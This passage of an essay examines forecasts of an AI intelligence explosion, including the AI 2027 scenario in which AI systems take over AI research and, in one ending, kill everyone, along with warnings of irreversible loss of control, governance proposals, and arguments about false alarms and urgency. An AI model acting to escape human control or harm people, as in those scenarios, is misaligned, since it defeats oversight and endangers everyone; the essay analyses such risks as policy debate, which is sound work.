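Those conditions are demanding. The calculation starts only after AI has taken over all of the research, and Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest there would be no explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow, which nobody yet knows. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that runaway growth, in which progress heads towards infinity at a fixed date, is harder to reach than recent economic models imply. His result is only partly reassuring, because he adds that growth could still be faster than exponential without running away.

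The paper asks governments to consider requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does, placing auditors inside companies, and preparing ways to pause particular projects. Governments would prepare these measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerged. This approach is a good answer to the evidence dilemma because people who disagree about the date can still agree on what should trigger action. Regular reporting would also speed up scientific assessment, since experts could follow the figures every month without waiting for companies to volunteer them.

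The current figures come from the companies. Anthropic reports that the share of its research that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Pachocki and Clark work for companies that the rules would bind, though InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) says they signed in a personal capacity. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* notes that the sceptic Yann LeCun took no part. The paper includes many caveats, but its writers are not a representative sample of the field.

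Press coverage weakened the paper's caveats. Chan and colleagues wrote that the window for action may close once an intelligence explosion begins. The headline of Olson (2026), *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, set a much lower threshold. AI systems already help to improve AI systems, so a reader could reasonably conclude that the window had begun to close. Chan and colleagues based the paper's most quotable date, mid-2028 for the automation of research projects that take months, on what they called "tentative extrapolations". Campaigners who quote the date may leave out the word "tentative".

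### Forecasts that moved

The best-known dated forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and his colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over AI research in 2027 and set off an intelligence explosion, and in one ending they kill everyone by the mid-2030s. Kokotajlo's median date for the explosion had already moved to 2028 when the scenario was published. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the team kept 2027 because it was still his single most likely year and changing it would have been annoying.

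In December 2025 the team published a new model that forecast the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had (AI Futures Project, *AI Futures Model*, 2025). Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on the Guardian's, said the end would come later and gave 2034 as the date for superintelligence. It quoted Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, as saying that many other people had also pushed their dates back.

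AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then reversed direction, moving Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" more than a year earlier. A company has an automated coder when it would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from August, moved the dates slightly earlier again. The references of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) list the November update under the title "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

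| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Most likely year 2027, Kokotajlo's median 2028 |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding | About 3–5 years later than in the old model |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AI timelines generally | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 "after all" |

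Part of the apparent retreat came from confusing two statistics. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, the team complained that newspapers had compared its old most likely year with its new median. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 30% chance, 2028 15%, 2029 10%, and spreads the rest over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2029, when the running total passes 50%. A journalist who reports the first number in April and the second in January will describe a two-year delay, although the forecaster has not changed her mind.

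The rest was real revision, which forecasters should do when evidence changes, but it causes problems for campaigns. A sign painted with "2027" in the spring of 2025 would have seemed wrong in January 2026 and right that November.

A warning without a date avoids this problem but leaves governments unsure how soon to act. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected gradual progress, said in September that he saw a meaningful risk of losing control of AI irreversibly "in the very near term". No single quiet year could prove him wrong, but a minister could not tell from his warning whether to act by spring or by the end of the decade.

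### What a quiet two years should do to belief

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that a threat is real. If it is real, there is a 30% chance that it will become visible within two years, and if it isn't, nothing will happen. Two years then pass and nothing happens.

Out of 100 such cases, the threat is real in 20, and signs of it appear in 6 of those. No signs appear in the other 14, or in the 80 cases where there is no threat. The legislator has seen no signs, so she is in one of these 94 cases, and the threat is real in 14 of them, or about 15%. Her belief should therefore fall from 20% to about 15%, which gives her little reason to drop the subject.

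Suppose campaigners had told her that the threat, if real, would certainly show itself within two years. It would have done so by now in all 20 dangerous cases, so her belief in what they told her should fall to zero. A threat that takes three years is still possible, but if she only heard the two-year version, she may dismiss both. The extra confidence probably won the campaigners attention at first, but they then lost everything they had gained because of it.

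Mohamed El Louadi, a management scholar in Tunis, makes a false-alarm argument of this kind in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025). He points out that the mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965 and nobody had observed one in the sixty years since. He says this demands "a Bayesian update toward skepticism" about catastrophe in the near future.

El Louadi is right about the direction of the update, but its size depends on how likely an intelligence explosion was in those years. Computers in 1975 or 1995 were far too weak to do AI research, so the absence of an explosion then is almost no evidence against one. Only the last few years provide much evidence, and the figures have changed since he wrote. AI completing a quarter of one company's research under supervision is closer to the self-sustaining loop Good described than anything El Louadi could cite in November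 2025, but it still isn't that loop.

He also shows that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI systems, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose sharply. But scores cannot exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as scores rose.

False alarms can do measurable harm. In a 2009 study of American tornado warnings, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that more people died in tornadoes in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. This is the best evidence of its kind, but it applies poorly to AI. People in tornado-prone areas receive warnings every year and learn how far to trust them. Because an extinction warning can come true only once, people cannot learn how far to trust such warnings in the same way.

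A warning can also look false because it worked. Programmers spent years fixing date errors before 2000, and when little broke on New Year's Day, many people decided that experts had exaggerated the danger. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises AI risk scenarios for leaving out how people react to predictions. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Expecting dangerous AI could likewise lead governments to race to build it first, or citizens to organise to stop it. In the example above, if precautions halved the chance of the threat showing itself from 30% to 15%, the legislator's belief in the threat would be about 17.5% after two quiet years. She should therefore ask what people did about a warning before she calls it a false alarm.

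### Scientists who campaign

Bengio both campaigns and leads expert assessments. This gives people who dislike his politics an easy reason to distrust those assessments, and any distrust could extend to colleagues who have not signed any campaign statements.

The best-known experiment on whether advocacy damages scientists' credibility found less harm than scientists tend to expect. In 2017 John Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans a social media post by an invented climate scientist. Some saw him report a finding, and others saw him urge action or support a particular policy. His credibility fell in only one of the six versions, when he called for more nuclear power stations. Trust in climate scientists as a group did not fall in any version.

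Taking sides in party politics seems to be riskier. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. Floyd Jiuyun Zhang later told some participants in a large American experiment about the endorsement. Trump supporters who learned of it trusted the journal less and asked for fewer of its articles on COVID-19 vaccines, while Biden supporters hardly changed their view of the journal.

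Neither experiment concerns AI, and nobody seems to have repeated either with AI scientists. If the results carry over, researchers would probably lose little trust by saying that the risk is serious and that governments should act. They may lose more by calling for a ban that divides the public, as with calling for nuclear power stations, and would lose more still by appearing beside one party's candidates. AI scientists have an advantage for now, because few Americans see AI as either party's issue.

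Staying silent also has a drawback. If the people who understand the evidence never say what they would do about it, company executives and activists will interpret it instead. A sensible compromise is to keep the assessment free of demands, campaign separately, and say openly which is which. Bengio more or less does this, although newspapers often identify him as chair of a panel when he is giving his own opinion.

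### Urgency and who gets to decide

Some scholars object to putting dates on the future at all. Bareis and colleagues found probabilities and deadlines throughout the academic literature on AI and existential risk. One paper proposed a 5% limit on acceptable risk, and another concluded that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100. They argue that such numbers sound impartial and make the people who use them look like experts on the future. They add that stories of a sudden leap in AI suggest people have only a brief chance to act.

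The criticism is fair when a number has no method behind it, as with Hubinger's 10%. But without numbers, people use words like "soon" and "likely", which are just as alarming, much harder to check, and too vague for a calculation like the legislator's.

Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, examined 31 texts on AI, most of them from the year after ChatGPT's release, including both 2023 letters. The texts were by enthusiasts, people who feared catastrophe and critics of both, and the researchers found calls for immediate action in all three groups. They worry that if the public accepts that there is no time for elections, hearings and public debate, power will pass to whoever claims to know what to do, often the technology companies. Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By*, reach a similar conclusion from just three texts,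 one from each of three rival camps. They think each camp treats the future as largely fixed and so narrows the choices that governments consider.

Some of the technical evidence against urgency is out of date, so critics of forecasts evidently have the same trouble keeping up with AI progress as people who write reports. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues cite GPT-4's trouble with arithmetic as a reason to doubt confident timelines. Within a year of their paper, Chan and colleagues described systems that complete research tasks taking human experts hours or days.

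Their political argument doesn't depend on GPT-4, and it is strongest against executives who say that only their own companies can handle the emergency. It is weaker against people who want a pause, because a pause would give Congress and other slow institutions more time. But somebody would have to order the pause first, and by the campaigners' own account there is little time to debate it.
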